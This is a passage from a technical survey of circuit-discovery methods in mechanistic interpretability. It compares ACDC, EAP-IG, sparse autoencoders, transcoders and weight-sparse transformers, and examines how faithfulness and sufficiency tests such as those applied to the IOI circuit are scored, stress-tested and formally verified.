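
Makou and colleagues compared ACDC with EAP-IG on their copying task. In the four Pythia models from 160M to 1.4B parameters, ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy. EAP-IG's circuits with the same number of connections kept 2–15%. In the larger models, EAP-IG needed three to five times as many connections to reach half of the full model's accuracy, and its circuits then contained 14–27% of the graph.

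This is a large gap, but it comes from one task and one way of using the scores. Makou and colleagues kept the top-scoring connections, which may not join up into a working circuit, instead of using the greedy selection that Hanna and colleagues recommend. Their result is strong evidence against treating the top k connections by EAP-IG score as a small circuit, but weaker evidence against EAP-IG with better selection.

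Attribution methods do better on broader benchmarks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models, and found that attribution and mask optimisation located circuits best. According to Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG had the best average performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which describes a later competition on the benchmark, reports that two additions worked particularly well: combining several methods, and filtering out components whose contribution is unstable.

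These results don't necessarily conflict with the ones at matched size. The competition scored the area under the faithfulness curve across many circuit sizes, so a method could score well if its medium-sized circuits were faithful, even if its smallest ones were not. The smallest circuits matter most when looking for a minimal sufficient set.

None of these scores limits how many useless connections enter a circuit by chance. If a researcher tested 32,491 irrelevant connections separately at the usual 5% level, about 1,600 would pass. *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits*, a 2026 method, uses a single threshold for the whole graph and a statistical test that limits family-wise error, the probability of admitting even one false connection. The simplest correction of this kind would require each connection to pass at a level of about 0.0000015. Such a strict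 test guards against superfluous connections but not missing ones, because it judges each connection by its marginal contribution, which may be almost zero if the connection has a working backup.

For a model the size of GPT-2 small and a few hundred prompts, ACDC is a reasonable choice if each search can take several hours. It tests real interventions, and every connection it keeps made a measurable difference when the search reached it. EAP-IG is better suited to a first look at a large model or to comparing many tasks, provided someone then tests the selected circuit with actual patching. It takes only a few times as long as plain EAP, so there is little reason to prefer the older version.

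Edge Pruning is preferable for finding a very small circuit, or when the prompts are too varied for a few hundred to represent them, but it needs more memory and some tuning. DiscoGP is the natural choice when the circuit must work with everything else set to zero.

EAP and ACDC also work well together. On the docstring task, Syed and colleagues used EAP to discard most of the connections and then ran ACDC on the rest, which recovered the known circuit better than EAP alone. However, ACDC can't test a connection that EAP has wrongly scored near zero and discarded, so the EAP step should err towards keeping connections.

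## Choosing between whole components, neurons and learned features

The size of the units limits how much a sufficient set can explain. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 234 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, so a circuit made of them is short. But each MLP block contains 9,216 neurons, and a circuit that includes the whole block doesn't show which of them matter. A search over individual neurons can leave out much more, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

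### Learned features and the error they leave

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. The rewriting is inexact:

x = Σ aᵢdᵢ + e.

Here x is the original activation, dᵢ is the fixed direction of feature i, aᵢ is how active that feature is, and e is the reconstruction error.

Whether a set of features is sufficient can depend on how the test treats the error e, so a sufficiency claim has to include that detail. Suppose a model gives the right answer whenever its activation in some direction is above 1. The activation is 3, with 1.5 from one feature and the rest from the error. The empty set of features is sufficient if the test keeps the error, but the set needs that feature if the test removes the error. If the feature supplied only 0.5, no set of features would be sufficient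 without the error.

The error can be large. With the public SAEs that Li and Subramani used for Gemma 2 2B, the share of variance left unexplained ranged from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a late one. They computed the error on the clean prompt and held it fixed, so any feature set found sufficient this way is sufficient only in combination with that error.

SAEs also make it hard to trace how one feature affects another through an MLP block, because each feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) addresses this with transcoders, which can replace an MLP block. A transcoder predicts the block's output from its input, using a wider layer in which few features are active at a time.

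Transcoders let researchers draw an attribution graph, which shows how features affect each other and the output on one prompt. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt, which makes the effects between features linear. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) defines the effect of feature s on feature t as aₛ × wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activation of s and wₛₜ is the strength of the connection. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), the graph also has a node for each transcoder's error and includes at most the 7,500 most influential features.

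Researchers then prune the weak nodes and connections to make the graph readable. This pruning doesn't test sufficiency, because it changes the graph without changing the model. The graph also applies to only one prompt, because it relies on frozen values, and it doesn't explain why the attention heads attended where they did.

### Whether circuits recur and whether they are specific

Li and Subramani measured how the size of the unit affects a circuit's consistency across examples of a task and its specificity to that task. They tested five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

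For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and took the top 10% as that example's circuit, Cᵢ. The task's circuit, S, contains the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. Two measures follow:

- Reuse is the average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|, the share of each example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If three examples have the circuits {a, b}, {a, b} and {a, c}, then S is {a, b} and reuse is (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3, or 83%.
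- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average it loses when another task's circuit is. If addition loses 60 points without its own circuit and an average of 58 without each of the others, the gap is 2 points.

They repeated the measurements with relevance patching (RelP), which resembles EAP-IG but calculates the gradients by different rules.

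| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms performance on a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits are specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recur across examples. Replacing the removed units with average values instead of zeros gave similar results.

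Component circuits overlap partly because they draw on a small pool of MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 units, most of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 such blocks. Two circuits that each contain 22 of the 26 must share at least 18. But this overlap can't fully explain the small specificity gaps, because the Llama and Qwen circuits contain more heads and overlap much less, and their gaps under EAP-IG are still below 3 points.

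Some components probably do general work that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six task circuits share 17 components. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads, one of which attends mainly to the start-of-text marker. Addition was the main exception, since removing the components that its circuit did not share with another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition and 25% of its accuracy on the other tasks.

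The scoring method also affects a component circuit more than the task does. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks averaged 0.56. A researcher comparing circuits from different papers could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

All of these experiments remove the task's circuit, so they test whether it is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. Low reuse suggests that a small set of shared neurons is unlikely to be sufficient for a whole task, but it doesn't rule out the possibility.

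Li and Subramani also tested SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and found that they behaved much like neurons. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, with most of the difference coming from addition. The specificity gaps were 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits had only about a tenth as many units (226 compared with 2,242), partly because Li and Subramani selected the top 10% of features that differed between the clean and corrupted prompts (at most about 3,100 per example), but the top 10% of all neurons (about 24,000).

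Combining circuits from many examples by keeping only their shared features can discard the features that produce the answer, as the IOI results show. At least half of the IOI prompts shared 256 features, and removing all 256 left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features instead made the right name at least 160,000 times less likely. The shared features apparently encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

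It isn't clear that learned features are worth training an SAE or transcoder for. Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as SAE features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, so they are the simpler choice for a sufficiency claim. Features are more useful when a person has to read the explanation. Whole components suit a description of an entire task, provided the researcher compares the circuit with circuits for unrelated tasks.

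### Whether the effects of features add up

Explanations made of features often rank them by their individual effects, which works best if the effects add up. In October 2026, Ma, Mei and Sala tested whether they do in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active sparse autoencoder (SAE) features at one layer and token position. They removed combinations of these features, kept everything else fixed (including the SAE's reconstruction error), and recorded the model's response. They used 256 combinations to fit a formula that adds a separate effect for each feature, and 128 others to test its predictions.

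Their measure is the share of the response's variance that the best such sum fails to explain. Suppose the response is 1 if two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Over the four combinations, its variance is 3/16. The best sum predicts −1/4 with neither feature, 1/4 with one and 3/4 with both, so it is wrong by 1/4 every time. The squared error is therefore 1/16, which is a third of the variance.

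Across 18 model–behaviour pairs, the unexplained share was often small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was about 2%. When Ma and colleagues replaced the features' contributions with random mixtures that had the same total, the median rose to 12%. The learned features did better than the random mixtures in all 18 cases, which is good evidence that SAEs find units with relatively independent effects.

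Adding a term for each pair of features improved the predicted ranking of new combinations in all 18 cases, but raised the average rank correlation only from 0.978 to 0.996. The correlation rose much more, from 0.59 to 0.78, in an experiment that combined features to steer a model's answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark.

When the features' effects are additive, keeping the features with the largest effects gives a set close to the smallest sufficient one, much as it does for a perceptron. But 16 features in one place are an easy case. A circuit may contain hundreds of features in different layers, where one feature can act through another or replace it when it is missing.

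### Transcoders that skip a step

The same feature often appears in several consecutive layers, and separate transcoders each have to learn it. A cross-layer transcoder avoids this by letting a feature read from one layer and write to the outputs of that layer's MLP block and all later ones. This makes attribution graphs smaller, but *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that it can also hide steps in the computation.

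The demonstration uses a tiny network with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. Four neurons in the first layer detect whether each pair differs:

ReLU(a − b − 1), ReLU(b − a − 1), ReLU(c − d − 1), ReLU(d − c − 1).

One neuron in the second layer adds their outputs, subtracts 1 and applies another ReLU, so it is active only if both pairs differ. The network cannot compute the answer without the signal from the first layer to the second.

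The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was active. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four inputs that make the expression true. These features wrote the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer preserved the original network's two-step computation. A set of first-layer features can therefore be sufficient in the cross-layer transcoder, even though the original network needs its second layer.

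The training objective encourages such shortcuts because it penalises active features but adds little penalty when an active feature writes to extra layers. Even when the penalty depends on the size of what a feature writes, it grows only with the square root of the number of layers if the feature writes equally to each. Writing to four layers therefore incurs twice the penalty of writing to one, while using four separate features would incur four times the penalty.

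Language models show signs of the same problem. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the two kinds of transcoder led to different explanations of how the model predicts the word "sell" in the MIT software licence. Separate transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs, and adjusting these features changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer transcoder, whose graph suggested pure memorisation.

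The evidence from Gemma is weaker than that from the toy example because nobody knows how the model makes this prediction, and it may have memorised the licence. One commenter argued that the difference matters only if the simplified circuit makes wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1. The researchers proposed a separate penalty on what a feature writes to each layer. Another commenter had already tried this on Qwen 3 and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

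### Training transformers with few connections

Another way to get small, readable units is to build them into the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most weights to be zero by keeping only the largest ones in each matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

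They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. The units were individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They trained a mask for each unit to keep the circuit small and its task loss low, and set removed units to their average value over the training data. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well.

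The circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. They performed the tasks with every other unit fixed at its average value, and removing only the circuit severely damaged performance. The necessity result is more informative, because the search chose each circuit for its ability to do the task alone. The circuits were not always minimal, since Gao and colleagues had to remove some useless units by hand.

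The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and nine connections. One early neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

A circuit for closing lists gave stronger evidence because it predicted a mistake. It detects nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. A long enough list should therefore dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

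The main drawback of sparse models is that they take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and used the maps to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became more likely to predict the other mark. This is only preliminary evidence that the two models use similar circuits.

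### Small circuits that work differently from the model

Conmy and colleagues had seen signs that learned masks can find circuits the full model doesn't use. Drori tested weight-sparse models for this problem in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (February 2026), using two-layer transformers trained on simple stories. The replication confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, though less consistently on a task about question marks. Drori removed units by setting them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, and then looked for signs that the circuits were unfaithful.

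One test searched for a circuit that could do a nonsense task, which was to predict "is" after a phrase with a male name, such as "when leo went to the woods", and "when" after one with a female name. The search found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of predicting "he" or "she" needed about 10 units. The nonsense circuit's larger size is reassuring, but the search could evidently assemble a behaviour that the model had no reason to learn.

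Drori also compared how the same units behaved in the pronoun circuit and in the full model. One attention head focused on the name in the full model but attended equally to every word in the circuit. The circuit still worked only because its remaining units carried almost no signal from words other than names. Other units also changed function, including one that distinguished questions from statements in the circuit but not in the full model.

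The most damaging test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. The two people in the search prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. When both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it could not have been relying on the second name. Of 100 searches from different starting points, 77 reached the target loss, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender prompts.

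Normalisation may have inflated the circuits' performance. Removing units shrinks the activations, and the final normalisation step scales them back up, so a weak signal for the right answer can become a strong one. Freezing the scaling factors at their values in the full model made the circuits much larger. It also improved their answers on same-gender prompts in one model, but worsened them in a smaller model.

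How far this undermines the original results depends on the replacement rule. Gao and colleagues used averages, and Drori acknowledges that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 more units for the pronoun task. One commenter disagreed about size, having generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, but still thought the changes in the units' behaviour clearly demonstrated the problem. Drori's criticism applies to the search rather than to sparse training itself, because both searches rewarded correct answers and small size without requiring the circuit to match the full model's internal computation.

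Another commenter described similar problems elsewhere and proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary tries to make the circuit fail by choosing which units outside it to remove. The circuit passes only if it remains sufficient whichever of those units are removed. This rules out circuits that work only because the errors from removed units happen to cancel. The adversary needs limits, since it could otherwise break a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise.

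### Explaining single weights

Circuits explain a behaviour on chosen prompts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead looked for the places where a single weight matters across text like the model's training data:

1. They set the weight to zero and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most.
2. A language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places.
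3. They restored the weight only where a function applied, and measured how much of the lost performance returned.
4. They then restored the weight everywhere else instead, to check that little performance returned.

An explanation passes if it applies to no more than half of all tokens, and if at least 75% of the lost performance returns in step 3 and at most 25% in step 4. This is a sufficiency test in which the kept set consists of places in the text. Keeping one weight in the sparse code model only at the words "import" and "from" recovered all of the lost performance, while keeping it only at other words recovered none.

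The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a successful explanation, first on one new text sample and then under a stricter test with ten.

| Model | Weights | One sample | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code model from Gao and colleagues | sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m | dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

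Changing the language model that wrote the explanations moved the percentages by up to 30 percentage points, but the ranking of the four models stayed the same. A successful explanation shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim did not test the explanations on a different kind of text.

Learned features might make the weights of dense models easier to read, but features have to share the residual stream, which creates connections that serve no purpose. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines these connections in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Writing out every connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million weights. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

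Removing the 70% of connections with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats. But the connections that improved its predictions still outnumbered its original parameters, so a description of this tiny model that holds for all its inputs would be far longer than a circuit for one task.

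## Testing whether a circuit is sufficient

After a search finds a candidate circuit, researchers have to check that it can produce the behaviour on its own. Many current checks originated in work on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, which Wang and colleagues traced by hand in GPT-2 small in 2022.

### The IOI circuit and its three tests

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues attribute these steps to three main groups of attention heads:

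- Duplicate token heads work at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and pass on its position.
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) work at the end of the prompt. They pick up that signal and turn the next group's attention away from "John".
- Name mover heads also work at the end. They attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The circuit has four other groups of heads. Previous token heads and induction heads detect the repeated name by another route. Negative name movers make the name they attend to less likely, which may protect the model from confident mistakes. The eight backup name movers normally don't copy "Mary" to the output, but they take over when the ordinary name movers are missing. Knocking out all the ordinary name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

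The circuit has 26 heads, each at particular token positions, and makes up 1.1% of the model's head-position pairs. Wang and colleagues also left every MLP block in place, so the set they kept was larger than the circuit. When they removed all the MLP blocks after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads are therefore sufficient only together with the MLP blocks.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. In the table, F is the average logit difference, M is the full model, C is the circuit with all other heads mean-ablated, and K is a further set of heads to remove.

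| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | F(C) is close to F(M) | gap of 0.46, or 13% of the full model's 3.56 |
| Completeness | C and M stay close after losing the same heads K, for every K in C | gap of up to 3.09, or 87% |
| Minimality | for each head, there is some K whose removal makes that head matter | every head changes F by at least 1% of 3.56 |

The circuit thus achieved 87% of the model's performance. It did less well on completeness. Because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, Wang and colleagues tested only random subsets, whole groups of heads, and subsets from a greedy search for the largest gap. The random subsets and whole groups produced only small gaps, but the greedy search found one of 3.09. The heads it removed came from several groups and had no obvious interpretation.

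They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, but removing random subsets or whole groups of heads was enough to show it was incomplete. A circuit can therefore score well on faithfulness without containing all the routes to the answer.

A set can pass this minimality test without being subset-minimal. Take f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at (1, 1, 1) again, and set removed variables to 0. The set {x1, x2, x3} passes because each variable matters once some other variable is removed, although x1 alone is sufficient. The set {x1} fails the completeness test because, once x1 is removed, the set gives 0 but the full function still gives 1. Only the faithfulness test concerns sufficiency, while the completeness and minimality tests together favour the set of everything the model can use for the task.

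Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" in an extra sentence should lead it to the wrong answer. The full model ranked the wrong name higher on 23% of such prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This supports the explanation, though they acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit.

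### The faithfulness score

Later papers usually put faithfulness on a common scale:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)).

Here m is the metric, such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, G is the full model, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. The ablated model scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Wang and colleagues' 87% is m(C)/m(G), which equals the common score only when m(∅) is 0. If the full model's logit difference is 3 and the circuit's is 2, m(C)/m(G) is 0.67. The common score is 0.5 if the ablated model's logit difference is 1, and 0.75 if it is −1.

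The score has no upper or lower limit. It rises above 1 if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers. It falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model, which could happen if it kept the negative name movers but lost the ordinary ones. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a circuit of learned features in Pythia-70m scored 3.48 on one kind of temporarily ambiguous sentence. This circuit greatly exaggerates the model's preference, so its score is no better than a score of 1.

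Averaging scores across prompts can hide errors in opposite directions. If a circuit scores 1.6 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, its average is a perfect 1.0, although it is wrong by 60% both times. Miller and colleagues found this problem in the IOI circuit. Its scores for the middle half of the prompts were spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

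The score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, the circuit's are 4 and 1, and the baseline is 0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.5/2.05, or 1.22. Dividing for each prompt and then averaging gives (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that dividing first gave the IOI circuit substantially higher scores.

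### How the ablation method changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that anyone testing a circuit must make: the size of the units; whether to ablate nodes, connections or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; whether to corrupt a clean run or restore a corrupted one; and whether to change the circuit or everything outside it. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all the same choices.

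They then varied the test of the IOI circuit. These changes all affected its score:

- Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially.
- Replacing activations with values from another prompt, instead of averages, lowered it. The difference was statistically significant for heads but not for connections.
- Ignoring the distinction between token positions lowered it.
- Calculating the averages from more prompts raised it.

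Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at those positions, which matches the original hypothesis most closely, the median score was well over 100%. Wang and colleagues might have trusted the circuit less or looked for a different one if they had seen this result.

A circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays gives a more extreme example. The model chooses among three sports, so guessing gives an accuracy of 33%, and ablating the whole model with averages gives roughly the same. Resampling ablation instead takes the replacement values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. These values carry a signal for a wrong answer, and both the fully ablated model and the circuit score 0%. The circuit was meant only to show where the model recalls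 the fact, so this result doesn't refute the original finding, but it shows that the replacement values can introduce a different answer.

Makou and colleagues saw a similar effect in circuits that ACDC had found with resampling ablation for their copying task. The circuits kept most of the full model's accuracy under resampling ablation, but their accuracy ranged from 0.14 to 0.68 under mean ablation. Under zero ablation, it fell almost to chance in the models with at least 410 million parameters.

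Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit in the same units used to define it. If the circuit is a set of connections, the test should ablate connections, and if the circuit specifies token positions, the test should too. They think no single replacement value for ablated activations is always correct, because the choice depends on whether the circuit has to produce a name at all or only pick the right one.

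### Which connections the test keeps

A test can also keep more of the model than the circuit contains. Suppose a search selects the connection from head A to head B, but not the one from A to head C. An edge-level test keeps only the connection to B. A source-level test keeps every connection from A, including the one to C, because at least one of them was selected. Makou and colleagues report that most circuit studies test at the level of whole components, which is similarly lenient.

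To measure the difference, they ran ACDC on five sets of prompts for the copying task and took the connections it selected for all five. Depending on the model, this shared core had an accuracy of 0.51 to 0.99 in the source-level test, but only 0.12 to 0.62 in the edge-level test. The gap between the two tests grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, to 85 points in the largest, with 1.4 billion.

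These figures describe an incomplete circuit. ACDC's complete circuits kept most of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models, so a source-level test could inflate their scores much less. The serious risk is that a source-level test makes a circuit that lacks important connections look nearly perfect.

Keeping extra connections can also lower the score. In Miller and colleagues' tests of the IOI circuit, ablating whole heads kept more connections than ablating individual connections, but gave lower scores, presumably because some of the extra connections pushed the model away from the right answer. When the claim concerns particular connections, an edge-level test prevents extra ones from raising or lowering the score.

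### Testing what each part computes

A circuit can pass all these tests even if the description of what its parts do is wrong. Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests the description as well. As Miller and colleagues explain, it replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the description is correct. For example, if a component is described as detecting whether a number is even, causal scrubbing can replace its activation on 4 with its activation on 10. If the output changes, the description must be wrong or incomplete.

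The method makes such replacements both inside and outside the circuit, and treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test is often impractical. Later work mostly dropped the requirement to explain each component and tested only whether a path affects the task.

Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this type on the heads that detect the repeated name, which they believed pass on the name's position rather than the name itself. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had a different position signal, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads. When they used prompts with different names in the same positions, the effect was less than 8% as large. This is good evidence that the position matters and the name hardly does, which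 a faithfulness score could not have shown.

### Comparing circuits with chance

Instead of deciding what counts as a good score, Shi and colleagues use statistical tests. Besides the test for unnecessary connections described earlier, they test two other properties:

- Equivalence: if the circuit is as good as the model, each should outperform the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: if the circuit contains everything relevant, the rest of the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's performance.

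The six circuits tested included two from tiny transformers whose weights were generated by a compiler and an induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring | failed | failed | passed |
| IOI | failed | failed | failed |
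| Greater-than | failed | failed | failed |

None of the four circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. But this test measures only how often the circuit does better than the model, not by how much. A circuit that was always very slightly worse would fail, while one that scored 1.6 on half of the prompts and 0.4 on the other half would pass, despite being badly wrong on all of them. In all three tests, the null hypothesis is also that the circuit is good, so a circuit may pass because there were too few prompts to reject it.

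Shi and colleagues therefore added more flexible tests, including one for whether a circuit is more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits. The published circuits were far from random. Makou and colleagues similarly compared each of 75 ACDC circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, and every circuit did better. This comparison is easy to pass, because random connections may not form a path from the input to the output.

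### Searching for the worst prompts

To guarantee that a circuit always works, its performance on the worst prompts matters more than its average performance. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso drew a million random pairs of clean and corrupted prompts for each of three tasks and calculated the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's. For the ten worst pairs for each circuit, they then compared the circuit's most likely next tokens with the model's.

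The greater-than circuit did best, with a much smaller divergence on its worst pairs than the other two. For the IOI and docstring circuits, the worst cases were more than five standard deviations from the mean. That distance alone is not very surprising, since the largest of a million draws from a normal distribution is typically almost five standard deviations above the mean. It matters here because the standard deviations were large. Makou and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the IOI circuit can fail systematically on harmless inputs.

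Wu and colleagues argue that many extreme faithfulness scores come from the metric, not the circuit. The score divides by the difference between the full model's results on the clean and corrupted prompts. If that difference is close to zero, even a small error produces a very large score. In the earlier example, the circuit scored 10 on the second prompt although its logit difference was only 0.9 too high.

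To test this, Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject–verb agreement task, so that no circuit had to compromise between prompts. Some scores were still about 20 away from the ideal value of 1. The worst scores tended to be on prompts where the full model responded weakly. When they measured the error without dividing it by the model's response, it tended to be smaller on those prompts than on others.

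A circuit of fixed size covers a smaller share of a weak response than of a strong one. When the model responds strongly, the most important connections contribute much more than usual, while the many minor ones contribute only slightly more. The minor connections therefore make up a larger share of a weak response, and a small circuit leaves most of them out.

The score for a single prompt can also change erratically with circuit size. One prompt's score was 0.27 away from 1 with 31 connections, but about 80 away with a larger circuit. A small circuit may match the model on one prompt by coincidence while computing something quite different. Wu and colleagues therefore also report a pessimistic score, the worst result at a given size or any larger one.

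Their explanation plausibly accounts for scores in the thousands of percent. It is less convincing for the wide spread among the middle half of the IOI prompts, since GPT-2 small usually prefers the right name by a clear margin. It also doesn't explain the large KL divergences that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, because calculating KL divergence doesn't involve dividing by the model's response.

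Wu and colleagues recommend totalling the circuit's responses and the model's responses separately across prompts, then dividing one total by the other. This gives less weight to prompts with a weak response and prevents a few prompts from dominating the score, but errors in opposite directions can still cancel. Reporting the average absolute error as well would show whether they do. The largest individual errors are also worth reporting, in the metric's original units.

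### Proof in place of sampling

Even a million prompts can miss the one on which a circuit fails. Hadad and colleagues instead use a verifier to prove that a circuit stays within a tolerance δ of the full network. They offer two kinds of certificate:

| Certificate | What varies | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the input, over a continuous region | the replacement values |
| Patching | the replacement values, over everything the removed units can produce on a continuous region | a finite list of inputs |

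Verifiers normally check a single network, but this claim compares two. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. For an input certificate, both parts receive the same input, and the removed units in the copy have fixed values. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than δ.

A small example shows why the two parts need to share an input. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), and the circuit keeps only the first term and sets the second to 0. For x between 0 and 1.3, the network's output lies between 0 and 1.6 and the circuit's between 0 and 1.3. These ranges alone allow the outputs to differ by as much as 1.6, but at any given x the difference is ReLU(x − 1), which is at most 0.3. At δ = 0.5, only the joint calculation certifies the circuit.

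For a patching certificate, the circuit runs on an input from the list, while the full network runs on any input in the region and supplies the values of the removed units. In the example, if the circuit runs on x = 0.5, the removed term can take any value from 0 to 0.3. The circuit's output then lies between 0.5 and 0.8, compared with 0.5 for the full network, so it again stays within the tolerance. Hadad and colleagues can also combine the two certificates in a single proof.

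They used the same greedy search with two tests, one that checked sampled inputs and one that required an input certificate. The units were neurons for MNIST and, for the other datasets, convolutional filters, which detect small patterns across an image. TaxiNet consists of runway images. "Held" is the percentage of circuits from the sampling search that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

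| Dataset | Average size, sampled | Held | Average size, certified | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

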